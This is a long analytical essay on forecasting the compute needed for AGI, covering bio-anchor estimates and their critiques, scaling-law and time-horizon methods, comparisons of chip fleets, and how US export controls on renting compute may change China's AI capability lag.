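Cotra's biggest mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms improve. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. She used a lower rate because she thought a broad, transformative system would improve more slowly than performance on one narrow test. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become easy, with little left to gain, while the frontier had much more room for improvement. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

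Algorithms account for only part of the error. Measured in orders of magnitude, they explain a little over half of the gap between Crox's two growth rates. The share is about three-quarters if Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6x a year in total, as Alexander says.

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 falls to about 4 × 10³¹ in 2026 and 5 × 10²⁹ in 2030. The faster catch-up rates in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) don't apply here, because no model has yet reached the level of capability in question. If methods could improve only 1,000-fold from their 2020 level, as Cotra assumed for the genome anchor, progress at 3x a year would reach that limit by late 2026.

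### Whether biology is a guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, rejects using the brain to estimate how much compute AGI would need. The brain shows that one method can produce general intelligence with a certain amount of computation, but an AI built differently might need far more or far less. Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI could eventually run on a home computer from 1995, which did around 10⁸ operations per second, a ten-millionth of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. Past forecasts also give some reason to doubt such estimates. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's speed to predict in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

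Yudkowsky also expected AGI well before 2050, because he thought researchers would probably find a better method if the current one took that long. Alexander thinks he was right about the timing but wrong about the reason. As of February 2026, nobody had replaced deep learning, and progress had come mainly from more compute and steady improvements.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, published three days after Alexander's essay, argues that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It estimates that GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT took about 100 times as much as the one before. The extra capability came largely from letting the model compute for longer before answering. One commenter replies that longer computation soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace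 larger training runs for long.

By an estimate cited earlier, the move to reasoning was worth about 10x in pre-training compute, or about one year's progress at 10.7x a year. A change of this size brings AGI closer but doesn't make the calculation useless. It is therefore only weak support for Yudkowsky's argument, which would be strongly supported by a discovery worth a million times as much compute.

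The same critic objects to combining the anchors. Nematodes did over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, and their thinking probably had no bearing on how human intelligence evolved. The critic argues that if Cotra's method could produce such a number, readers should distrust her other anchors too. Alexander answers that the extremes cancel out and that the result barely changes without them. He is right, given the weights, because the median stays within the medium-horizon anchor even if we drop the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors. But this shows only that the extremes did little harm, so the medium-horizon anchor still needs its own evidence.

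### Inferring compute from scaling laws

Without relying on biology, Epoch AI's 2023 "direct approach" estimates how much training a model needs before its writing is indistinguishable from a person's over a text of a given length. If a model can write whole research papers that an expert can't tell from real ones, it can presumably do the thinking that goes into them.

The scaling law quoted earlier makes this calculable. Training with C FLOP leaves an avoidable prediction error of 1,070 × C^(−0.155) per token. This is also the average evidence per token by which a perfect judge could tell the model's text from a human's. Suppose the judge decides once the odds reach 100 to 1, which takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of evidence. To pass as human for k tokens, the model needs

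C = (1,070 × k ÷ 4.6)^(1/0.155).

For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the compute required, C, is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the same as Cotra's figure for evolution. But human judges miss most of the evidence. If a person needs 50 times as much text as a perfect judge, k is effectively 200 tokens, and C falls to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

The odds, the length and the factor of 50 are illustrative, and the result is extremely sensitive to them. Doubling the length of the text, for example, multiplies the compute by nearly 90, because the exponent is about 6.5. The scaling law's exponent comes from training runs many orders of magnitude smaller than the one being estimated. Epoch treated its result as an upper limit, because an AI might do a scientist's work without being able to imitate one perfectly.

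An estimate can also start from a guess about model size. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (Windows on Theory, 2022) suggests that 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters may be enough, on the optimistic assumption that AGI requires only scale. With the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, the first formula for training compute gives 1.2 × 10²⁸ to 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### Uncertainty of many orders of magnitude

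Some critics think a single figure for AGI does more harm than good when reasonable assumptions give answers so far apart. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* explains when rough estimates work. If an analyst multiplies five factors and each is wrong by about 2x, the errors partly cancel, and the typical total error is

2^√5 ≈ 4.7.

But Cotra's horizon length alone spans a billionfold range, and estimating the other factors carefully doesn't narrow it. A commenter on the essay says he had a similar problem with a market forecast, where plausible scenarios differed by more than 1,000x, so he described the scenarios instead of giving a number.

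Cotra published a probability distribution as well as a median. A commenter on her draft says that people who disagree with her can enter their own distribution and keep the rest of the framework. The distribution was still too narrow. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who criticised the model for fixing the halving times of prices and of algorithmic requirements instead of treating them as uncertain. If Cotra had varied them, she would have given more weight to early dates and might have seen how much depended on the rate of algorithmic progress.

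Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more basic objection. He argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence with any amount of compute, because text contains too little about the physical world and predicting one token after another is a poor way to plan. He favours systems that learn from video and predict the consequences of actions. If he is right, the direct approach measures the wrong thing, since a model could get steadily better at predicting text without gaining the missing abilities. Carlsmith's estimate would be unaffected, because it assumes the right software. LeCun's argument applies less clearly to recent models, which learn partly through reinforcement learning.

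### Extrapolating without a threshold

Many recent forecasts don't estimate a compute requirement. They extend the trend in some measure of AI ability to predict when it will reach a level that seems sufficient. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three months since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at about four months. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, but considers results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

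A forecast also needs an end point. According to Alexander, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would begin to accelerate its own development seriously at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times Mythos Preview's 16, so reaching it takes

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings.

The doublings would take 13 months at four months each, which points to the spring of 2027, or 23 months at seven months each, which points to early 2028. Alexander warns that horizons on METR's scale may not translate perfectly into real work.

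He also uses METR's results to judge Cotra's anchors, and concludes that they rule out her shortest horizon and make her longest unlikely. The results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because METR's horizon is the length of task a finished model can do, while Cotra's is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change in training helped. A model might learn to do month-long projects from feedback on much shorter pieces of them.

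A trend forecast still implies a compute requirement. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7x a year, it rises about 14-fold in 13 months, and physical training compute rises about fourfold. Extrapolation from Grok 4 suggests that the largest runs of early 2026 took roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. The trend implies that a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027 would produce a model with a month-long time horizon. Matching that run with 2020 methods would take about 10³¹ FLOP, 3,000 times less than Cotra's median for transformative AI.

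Some of that difference exists because a month-long horizon is easier to reach than a transformed economy. The calculation also credits training compute with gains that came from letting models work longer on each answer. And it holds only while labs keep adding compute at the recent rate. If a shortage of chips or money slowed that growth, the time horizon would probably grow more slowly too, and a forecast based only on task lengths would miss the slowdown.

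## Testing whether existing fleets are already enough

"Enough compute for AGI" can mean enough to run a finished system, enough to train one by a known method, or enough to discover the method. Carlsmith estimates that running one system takes perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32, so training could take as little as that with a good enough method. Evolution found the brain's method by blind trial and error, which took about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

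Cotra treated the last two figures as competing estimates of training compute. But the human genome has fewer than a billion bytes, far too few to hold what an adult knows, so evolution must have supplied mainly the brain's design and its ways of learning. Evolution's total is therefore closer to the compute needed to discover such a design than to the compute needed to train it.

To compare fleets with these figures, assume as before that each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. In 90 days, or 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, a fleet of n chips delivers

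n × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ n × 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running, assuming installation takes three months.

| Fleet | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, May 2026 | 20,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 35 hours |
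| A round million | 1 million | 3 × 10²⁷ | 42 minutes |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 5 × 10²⁷ | 24 minutes |
| World, end of 2025 | 16 million | 5 × 10²⁸ | Under 3 minutes |

OpenAI's fleet has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's threefold, so by the end of 2026 the last two rows may be too low by about those factors. But no lab gives all its chips to one training run, and the chips are rarely all in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had chips equivalent to 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That campus alone would deliver 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

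### Running a finished system

At 40% utilisation, 2.5 H100s supply 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. DeepSeek's 20,000 H100s could therefore run 8,000 systems at human speed, while OpenAI's fleet could run about 700,000 and all the world's chips 6.4 million. A system running nonstop works about 4.4 times as many hours a year as an employee who works 2,000, so DeepSeek's chips would do the work of about 35,000 people. All the world's chips would do the work of 28 million, less than 1% of the world's workforce. Existing chips could run AGI, but only enough of it to replace a small part of human labour.

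Higher estimates of the brain's compute reduce the number of systems each fleet could run, but most fleets would still be large enough. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, DeepSeek could run 80 systems, or 16 if each needed 100 terabytes of memory (1,250 H100s). The conclusion changes only near 10²¹ FLOP per second, where one system would take 2.5 million H100s, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Carlsmith put the chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹ FLOP per second below 10%.

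The result is similar for present models. A model with 800 billion active parameters needs 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per token. Waiting for memory slows chips down when they generate text, but even if DeepSeek's chips reached only 10% of their top speed, they would produce 1.25 million tokens per second, enough to run 25,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. Running a few thousand copies for research takes far less compute than serving millions of customers at a low price, which is presumably what Liang had in mind when he doubted that DeepSeek could afford to use a model of this size.

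### Training by a known method

The fleets differ much more in what they could train. The table below divides Cotra's medians by 729 to account for six years of 3x annual gains in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. It also includes two unadjusted estimates that don't depend on biology: the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that recent trends imply for a model able to do month-long tasks, and the low end of the 2022 guess based on model size. The training times assume that each fleet does nothing else.

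| Estimate | FLOP needed | DeepSeek | OpenAI | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 20 days | 5.5 hours | 36 minutes |
| Month-long tasks, by trend | 5 × 10²⁷ | 20 years | 83 days | 9 days |
| 10 trillion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 48 years | 200 days | 22 days |
| Short horizon | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 540 years | 6 years | 8 months |
| Genome | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 5,400 years | 62 years | 7 years |
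| Medium horizon | 4 × 10³¹ | 160,000 years | 1,900 years | 200 years |
| Long horizon | 1.4 × 10³⁴ | 54 million years | 620,000 years | 68,000 years |
| Evolution | 1.4 × 10³⁸ | 540 billion years | 6 billion years | 680 million years |

Within a year, DeepSeek's fleet could reach only the lifetime anchor. OpenAI's could also reach the two estimates that don't depend on biology, and all the world's chips together could reach the short-horizon anchor. To reach the evolution anchor, the world's chips would need slightly longer than evolution took. Cotra puts most of the weight in her forecast on anchors that need more compute than the world's chips could supply in a year, so by her forecast that much compute would probably not be enough.

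The lifetime anchor is the only one DeepSeek has enough compute to reach, but Grok 4 was trained with more compute than that and isn't AGI. The unadjusted figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is better evidence that a far more efficient method exists. A person who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 230 million by the age of 32, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. People also learn from sight, touch and practice, but they clearly learn much more from each sentence than V3 did.

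Existing fleets can also do more as methods improve. If better methods cut the compute required by a factor of three each year, then in less than two years the short-horizon requirement would shrink to what OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet can compute in one year. It would take almost six years to shrink to what DeepSeek's 20,000 chips can compute in one year. For the medium-horizon anchor, the waits are seven years for OpenAI and eleven for DeepSeek. Liang told his investors that he would write off Nvidia's chips over about five years and Huawei's over three at most, so most of DeepSeek's current chips would be out of service before either of its waits ended.

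These waits depend heavily on how much efficiency has already improved. If methods have improved 6x a year since 2020, Cotra's requirements are another 64 times lower. OpenAI's fleet could then finish a short-horizon run in 36 days, although a medium-horizon run would still take 29 years. The largest fleets are therefore enough for training if recent trends lead to AGI, or if feedback over short periods is sufficient. DeepSeek's fleet is enough only if someone finds a method much closer to the brain's.

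### Finding the method

Liang gave no figure for the compute AGI would need. He described progress as a staircase, with chain of thought (reasoning step by step before answering) in 2025, agents in 2026 and continual learning next. He said agents will reach their limit without being able to replace employees. He compared the cheap search for continual learning to "having a lucky dip" (in The Low Down's translation), which anyone can try. He expects general intelligence to follow easily once researchers have solved continual learning.

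A rough calculation supports him if researchers can add continual learning to a finished model. Suppose a model the size of V4-Pro works for 60 days at 50 tokens per second and learns from everything it writes, or 2.6 × 10⁸ tokens. Producing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and learning from it takes 6, so the trial needs

8 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (2.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 10²⁰ FLOP.

DeepSeek's fleet performs that many in 13 seconds. A thousand such trials would use less than four hours of its capacity, so researchers would spend far more time waiting for each trial to finish than waiting for chips.

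Experiments take far more compute if a model has to learn this way from the start of pre-training, because each trial then requires training a new model. In a year, DeepSeek's whole fleet could repeat V3's pre-training about 75 times or GPT-4's training 12 times, but one run the size of Grok 4's would take two years. The half of OpenAI's fleet that goes to research could do about 3,300 runs the size of V3's, 520 the size of GPT-4's, or 22 the size of Grok 4's in a year. If a new method's benefit appears only in models as large as Grok 4, DeepSeek has almost no chance of finding it by experiment.

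Some of Liang's other remarks suggest that discovery takes more compute than a lucky guess would. 李 and 温 quote him as saying that DeepSeek chose its model sizes to fit its chips, not because models of that size were good enough. He told the investors that a shortage of compute holds back Chinese researchers' development by giving them fewer chances to experiment. BestHub's *60 Thoughts of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng* includes his earlier remark that repeating existing work takes little training, while original research takes many experiments, more compute and skilled people.

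He also said that DeepSeek would certainly build AGI if its team stayed together, and that other problems could delay it by a year or so at most. His statements are consistent if compute affects when a lab succeeds much more than whether it does. But he offered no evidence for that limit on the delay, and he was speaking to investors who had just funded the team.

Chinese developers disagree about how much further scaling can go. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, an account of the January 2026 conference in Beijing, describes the returns to scaling as starting to diminish, while Liang sees no limit yet. Diminishing returns would make a new method more valuable, but Chinese labs might not be the ones to find it. According to a LongPort summary from the same month, China has a good chance of overtaking the United States within the existing approach,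 but at most a 20% chance of leading in a new one, because American investment in basic research is several orders of magnitude larger. The 20% figure is an impression of industry opinion, and nobody has explained how to calculate it.

One comparison is the compute OpenAI had when it developed its first reasoning model, o1, though the next discovery could take more or less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024, the year it announced o1. Even 103,000 is five times what DeepSeek had in May 2026, and OpenAI was also using its chips to serve ChatGPT's users. By the end of 2025, each of the five largest American labs had more than 386,000. If the next step takes about as much compute to find as reasoning did, each of them probably has enough.

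Beyond that level, more compute doesn't reliably put a lab ahead. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in programming with agents. Meta's AI lab had nearly a million H100-equivalents and was still trying to catch up. So although major advances have come from labs with large fleets, this is only moderate evidence that the fleets produced them. Those labs also had more money, more data and many of the best-known researchers.

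### The cost of being first

The first lab to build AGI has to pay for its failures as well as its success. Suppose the successful run takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Before it, the lab tests 50 ideas at 1% of that size and the best five at 10%, and one full-size run fails. Measured in successful runs, the total is

50 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

OpenAI's fleet would need 250 days for all the attempts, including the failures, compared with 83 days for the successful run alone. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio could be much higher if small tests give misleading results. A lab that learns the method can skip the failed attempts.

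Repeating the result also takes less compute as time passes. If the successful run took 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the catch-up rates of 16x to 60x a year applied, the same result a year later would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the 16x rate and 8 × 10²⁵ at the 60x rate. DeepSeek's 20,000 chips would then need 15 months or four months, respectively, instead of 20 years.

DeepSeek could finish even sooner by waiting a little longer to start, because better methods would shorten the run by more than the extra wait. The fastest plan is to wait 17 months and train for four if methods become 16x more efficient each year, or to wait 13 months and train for three if they become 60x more efficient. DeepSeek would match the first AGI after 16 to 22 months without buying more chips.

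That estimate assumes that catch-up rates measured on benchmarks also hold for AGI, but followers would have much less to learn from if a lab kept its AGI private. The estimate also leaves out DeepSeek's own failed experiments and assumes that the final run uses every chip the company has.

### Whether AGI already exists

Jay (2026) reported in March, in *Jensen Huang's outrageous statement*, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believes AGI has already arrived. If he is right, existing fleets were enough to find the method, train the model and run it. The largest training runs of early 2026 took roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, so training AGI could not have needed much more. DeepSeek still could not have trained such a model at the same time, because a run of that size would take its fleet four years.

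Huang's claim depends on a looser definition than the one used here. Liang agrees that today's AI outperforms people when given complete instructions and all the relevant context. But nobody can write down everything an employee learns over months in a job, and Liang doesn't count a system that depends on such instructions as AGI. The tests also leave a large gap between METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which was at least 16 hours, and the months-long projects in many jobs.

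Modest revenue doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived, because the number of chips limits how much even an AI that could do nearly all intellectual work would earn. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion in May 2026, a tiny part of the world economy. If Anthropic used a third of 1.9 million H100-equivalents to serve customers, and each human-level system needed 2.5 of them, it could run about 250,000 systems, doing the work of 1.1 million people. At $50,000 per person, that work would earn about $55 billion a year, not much more than Anthropic's actual revenue.

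The labs' own hiring is a better test. At $1.50 per hour each, 2.5 H100s cost about $33,000 a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were still paying junior researchers around $350,000 in 2026, although both companies can use their best models without restriction. If those models could do nearly all of a researcher's work for a tenth of the cost, the companies would have little reason to hire people for it. The pay figures and METR's result, both from the first half of 2026, show that the models available then were not AGI in this sense. The labs have released stronger models since, so some doubt remains about the newest ones.

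### Who could build it

At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. How many chips a one-year training run needs, and so how many organisations could attempt it, depends on which estimate is right. The costs below assume $40,000 per installed chip.

| Training requirement | H100s for one year | Cost of chips | Who had enough at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (one human lifetime) | 80 | $3 million | Many companies and universities |
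| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (recent trends) | 400,000 | $16 billion | The five largest American labs |
| 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP (short horizon) | 11 million | $440 billion | Nobody |

If a method close to the brain's exists and someone finds it, the date of AGI depends on ideas. Any of hundreds of research groups might have the right one, and limits on chip sales could do almost nothing to keep the method from a country that already has thousands of chips. DeepSeek would be a serious contender. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reported that the company set out from the beginning to research AGI as well as to replicate ChatGPT, and Liang's "lucky dip" makes sense as a strategy for a company that expects AGI to need little compute.

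If the requirement is closer to what recent trends imply, a few American labs already have enough chips, and DeepSeek would need 20 times as many as it has. Even if DeepSeek could buy the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, they would cost more than twice the $7.4 billion it raised in 2026. In this case, restrictions on chip sales would delay a follower by about a year, which is meaningful but limited. If present lags continued, a follower with unrestricted access to chips might match the first AGI in four to eight months, while one with only 20,000 chips would need 16 to 22 months.

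If AGI takes 10²⁹ FLOP or more, its date depends on how fast companies can make and install chips and how fast better methods reduce the compute needed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the holdings of Google, the largest owner, at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. That is less than half of what a one-year run of that size would take. In that case, only a few American companies could hope to be first, unless a government combined several companies' fleets.

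The requirement implied by recent trends is the best supported of the three, because it is based on models that labs have built. But it assumes that a model able to do month-long tasks would be AGI or close to it. If continual learning is a separate obstacle, as Liang believes, a lab could use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to build a better agent and still not have AGI.

Labs with large fleets would keep an advantage even if the method needed little compute. If DeepSeek found the method first, it could run about 8,000 systems at human speed, while OpenAI could run about 700,000 as soon as it learned the method. Liang expects AI to speed up AI research, and 700,000 artificial researchers would probably make faster progress than 8,000, although they would also compete with their own experiments for chips. OpenAI might learn the method soon after DeepSeek, because Liang told his investors that DeepSeek would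 probably publish even its strongest models.

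## Forecasting how the gap will change

To forecast the capability lag, an analyst projects each side's chip supply, estimates how much of it one project can use, adjusts for differences in efficiency, and converts the result to months. The analyst also states in advance what would prove the forecast wrong. In early December 2026, much of the uncertainty came from a two-week-old American rule that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad.

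### China's chips

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about a fifth of its total compute from data centres abroad. It puts the share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100s, for the large clusters that frontier training requires. These estimates imply that China has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents in large clusters and, if nearly all the rented chips are in such clusters, about 6 million in total. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative. In April, it estimated that China rented more than a third of its total compute.

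Epoch's count of the world's chips leads to a similar ratio. If the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 tripled each year, there were about 44 million by late November 2026, and China's 6 million would be 14% of them. If the United States had kept the 75% share that the AI Futures Project gave it for 2024, it would have 33 million, or 5.5 times as many as China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, puts the ratio at about six before any tightening.

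Renting grew out of a gap in the earlier rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule banned shipping advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries then began to serve Chinese customers. In May 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, confirmed that Chinese companies still needed licences for such chips outside China. In November, BIS (2026) issued the rule on remote access.

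The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of its numbers in bits. An H100 has 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units, so the limit is

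12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Linked data centres count together, and renting through an intermediary also counts. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA.

ChinaTalk estimates that each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops will set China's frontier compute back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop about half of the rented compute. That is far from certain, because BIS will decide each licence separately and has published no criteria. The rule also exempts compute used only to recommend content. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one short-video company, probably ByteDance, so a broad reading of the exemption could cover a large part of the rented chips. The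 rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States.

Some companies have already reacted. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent shortly before the rule came out. The Business Times reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. An analyst quoted in the Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* thinks middlemen might also lease chips in Japan or Kazakhstan.

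Permitted chip sales don't make up the shortfall. A January 2026 rule limits shipments of an approved chip to China to half of what American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026), which leaves little room for growth once those customers move to newer chips. China has also in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push companies towards domestic chips, although Hindustan Times reports large stocks in Hong Kong that Beijing could let in. ByteDance and Alibaba asked to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-East Asia, which would have roughly doubled the compute China has abroad, but BIS returned the applications without a decision.

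Domestic chips are the other source of compute. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* forecasts no Chinese chip as good as the H100 before late 2027, and projects that Nvidia's best chip that year will be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. Feith, in a paper on the Hudson Institute's site, puts the ratio at five to eight now and possibly 17 by 2027. The two projections probably compare different chips or number formats, so neither should be used directly to count H100-equivalents. If an Ascend 950 is worth half an H100, Huawei would have to deliver about 2.4 million of them to replace all the compute China rents in large clusters.

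Huawei's output depends on two suppliers, SMIC and CXMT. SMIC makes Huawei's processors with older equipment, and Epoch AI considers chip manufacturing China's first bottleneck. CXMT has begun making HBM3, a type of fast memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Raising that to three-fifths would triple the usable memory from the same factory, so the usable share is one of the most informative numbers a forecaster can follow. The AI Futures Project expects China to make advanced chips in significant amounts in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States also enforces strict controls on chipmaking equipment.

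The controls affect each lab differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips. DeepSeek has therefore accepted slower chips in exchange for a supply that Washington can't easily cut off. Triolo thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether the Huawei-based systems can sustain long training runs. Alibaba and Tencent have large stocks of Nvidia chips, but Tencent's president has said the new rule will slow its model training.

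Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which could delay Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027. If each new model were as close to the leaders at release as before, a 12-month interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three.

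### America's chips

American companies are still expanding much faster. Anthropic's five largest computing contracts alone average about $103 billion a year, and Epoch AI expects the frontier labs soon to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by ChinaTalk, forecasts 56 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. Before the new rule, it had expected Chinese internet companies to lease nearly 4 gigawatts abroad by 2029.

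Electricity could slow this expansion. The AI Futures Project doubts that it will be a serious obstacle before 2029, but thinks that in the 2030s China's advantage in energy would matter. Political resistance may arrive sooner, since Rhodium Group describes a growing backlash against new data centres at the time of the November 2026 elections. Suppose American compute merely doubles in 2027 instead of tripling. The ratio to China's compute would be a third lower than otherwise, which would shorten the lag by

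12 × ln 1.5 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.8 months.

The labs' own pauses have had a smaller effect so far. OpenAI halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and in late September the Associated Press reported a broader pause in training its latest models. If rivals keep working, a pause can shorten their lag by at most the length of the pause. The effect of a two-week pause is hardly measurable, but a three-month pause by all the leading labs could cancel most of the lag that the rental rule is likely to add. Rhodium Group notes that supporters of slower development use this to argue for tighter controls, because the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

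### From chips to months

Rhodium Group projects the national ratio in two scenarios. In one, the Trump administration closes the unregulated channels but lets Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers. In the other, it strictly enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws permission to sell the H200. The table converts each ratio to a change in the lag, starting from the present ratio of six. It assumes that the leaders' effective compute grows 15x a year and that each lab keeps its share of its country's chips.

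| Scenario | Ratio in 2027 | Change in lag | Ratio in 2030 | Change in lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting allowed, weak Chinese chip production | 7x | +1 month | 5x | −1 month |
| Renting allowed, strong Chinese chip production | 7x | +1 month | 3x | −3 months |
| Strict controls, weak Chinese chip production | 12x | +3 months | 17x | +5 months |
| Strict controls, strong Chinese chip production | 12x | +3 months | 5x | −1 month |

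If the American total tripled from 33 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, a ratio of 7x would mean China's compute had grown from 6 million to 14 million, while 12x would mean it had grown only to 8 million. By 2030, China's domestic production matters more than American policy on renting.

The second step, deciding how much compute one project can use, matters even more. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would soon pool a tenth of the world's compute in one project. That would now be 4.4 million H100-equivalents, more than the 3.6 million China has in large clusters. Excluding the third of those that are rented leaves 2.4 million. OpenAI probably had 5 to 6 million by late November, 2 to 2.5 times that number. This corresponds to a lag of three to four months, while the lag based on DeepSeek's own fleet would be 14 to 23 months.

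But to pool their chips, ByteDance and Alibaba would have to give up ones that now serve their customers, and engineers would have to divide the work among distant sites and incompatible hardware. A single project would also try fewer independent approaches than several labs do. In December 2026, Chinese companies were still looking for chips separately.

The third step is to account for efficiency. Copying and distillation now reduce the effect of a tenfold compute gap to that of a threefold or fourfold one. If the American labs' defences stopped distillation completely, the lag would grow by three to five months, on top of any effect from chips. The defences probably won't stop it completely, because Moonshot has begun to train on outputs from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to The Business Times.

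Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy that falls between its two scenarios. If this produces a compute ratio of 9x by late 2027 and distillation becomes somewhat harder, a current lag of six or seven months would grow to about nine months, with a plausible range of six to 13. New chips take months to affect released models, so much of the change might not appear until 2028.

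Two results would count against this forecast. If BIS refused most licences and Chinese models still averaged less than six months behind throughout 2028, compute would matter less than the formula implies. If the lag exceeded a year even though BIS approved most licences, the usual estimates would have understated the value of distillation or of the leaders' research. Earlier signs will include BIS's licensing decisions after 17 February and whether a lab can train a leading model entirely on Chinese chips, which Kyle Chan of Brookings calls the real benchmark.

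### The named forecasts so far

The AI Futures Project expected the United States to keep about five times China's compute through 2027, and China to stay three to six months behind even after pooling its compute. The compute forecast has held up well, with current estimates at about 5.5x to 6x. The project's own inputs implied a slight increase. If Chinese companies spend a quarter as much as American companies on chips and pay 60% more for each unit of compute, American companies buy 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much new compute. The lag has also been close to the forecast, mostly four to eight months, but China achieved this without pooling.

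The forecast also dismisses the idea that Chinese researchers could make up for missing chips. In the project's model, 1,000 times as much top research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, because researchers would wait for compute. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would barely register. Its numbers don't support that conclusion. A constant power law that turns 1,000 into 25 has an exponent of

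ln 25 ÷ ln 1,000 ≈ 0.47,

so four times the talent would make research 1.9 times as fast. The project's other reasons are stronger. It doubts that China has such an advantage, given how many foreign researchers work in America, and it expects methods to leak in both directions.

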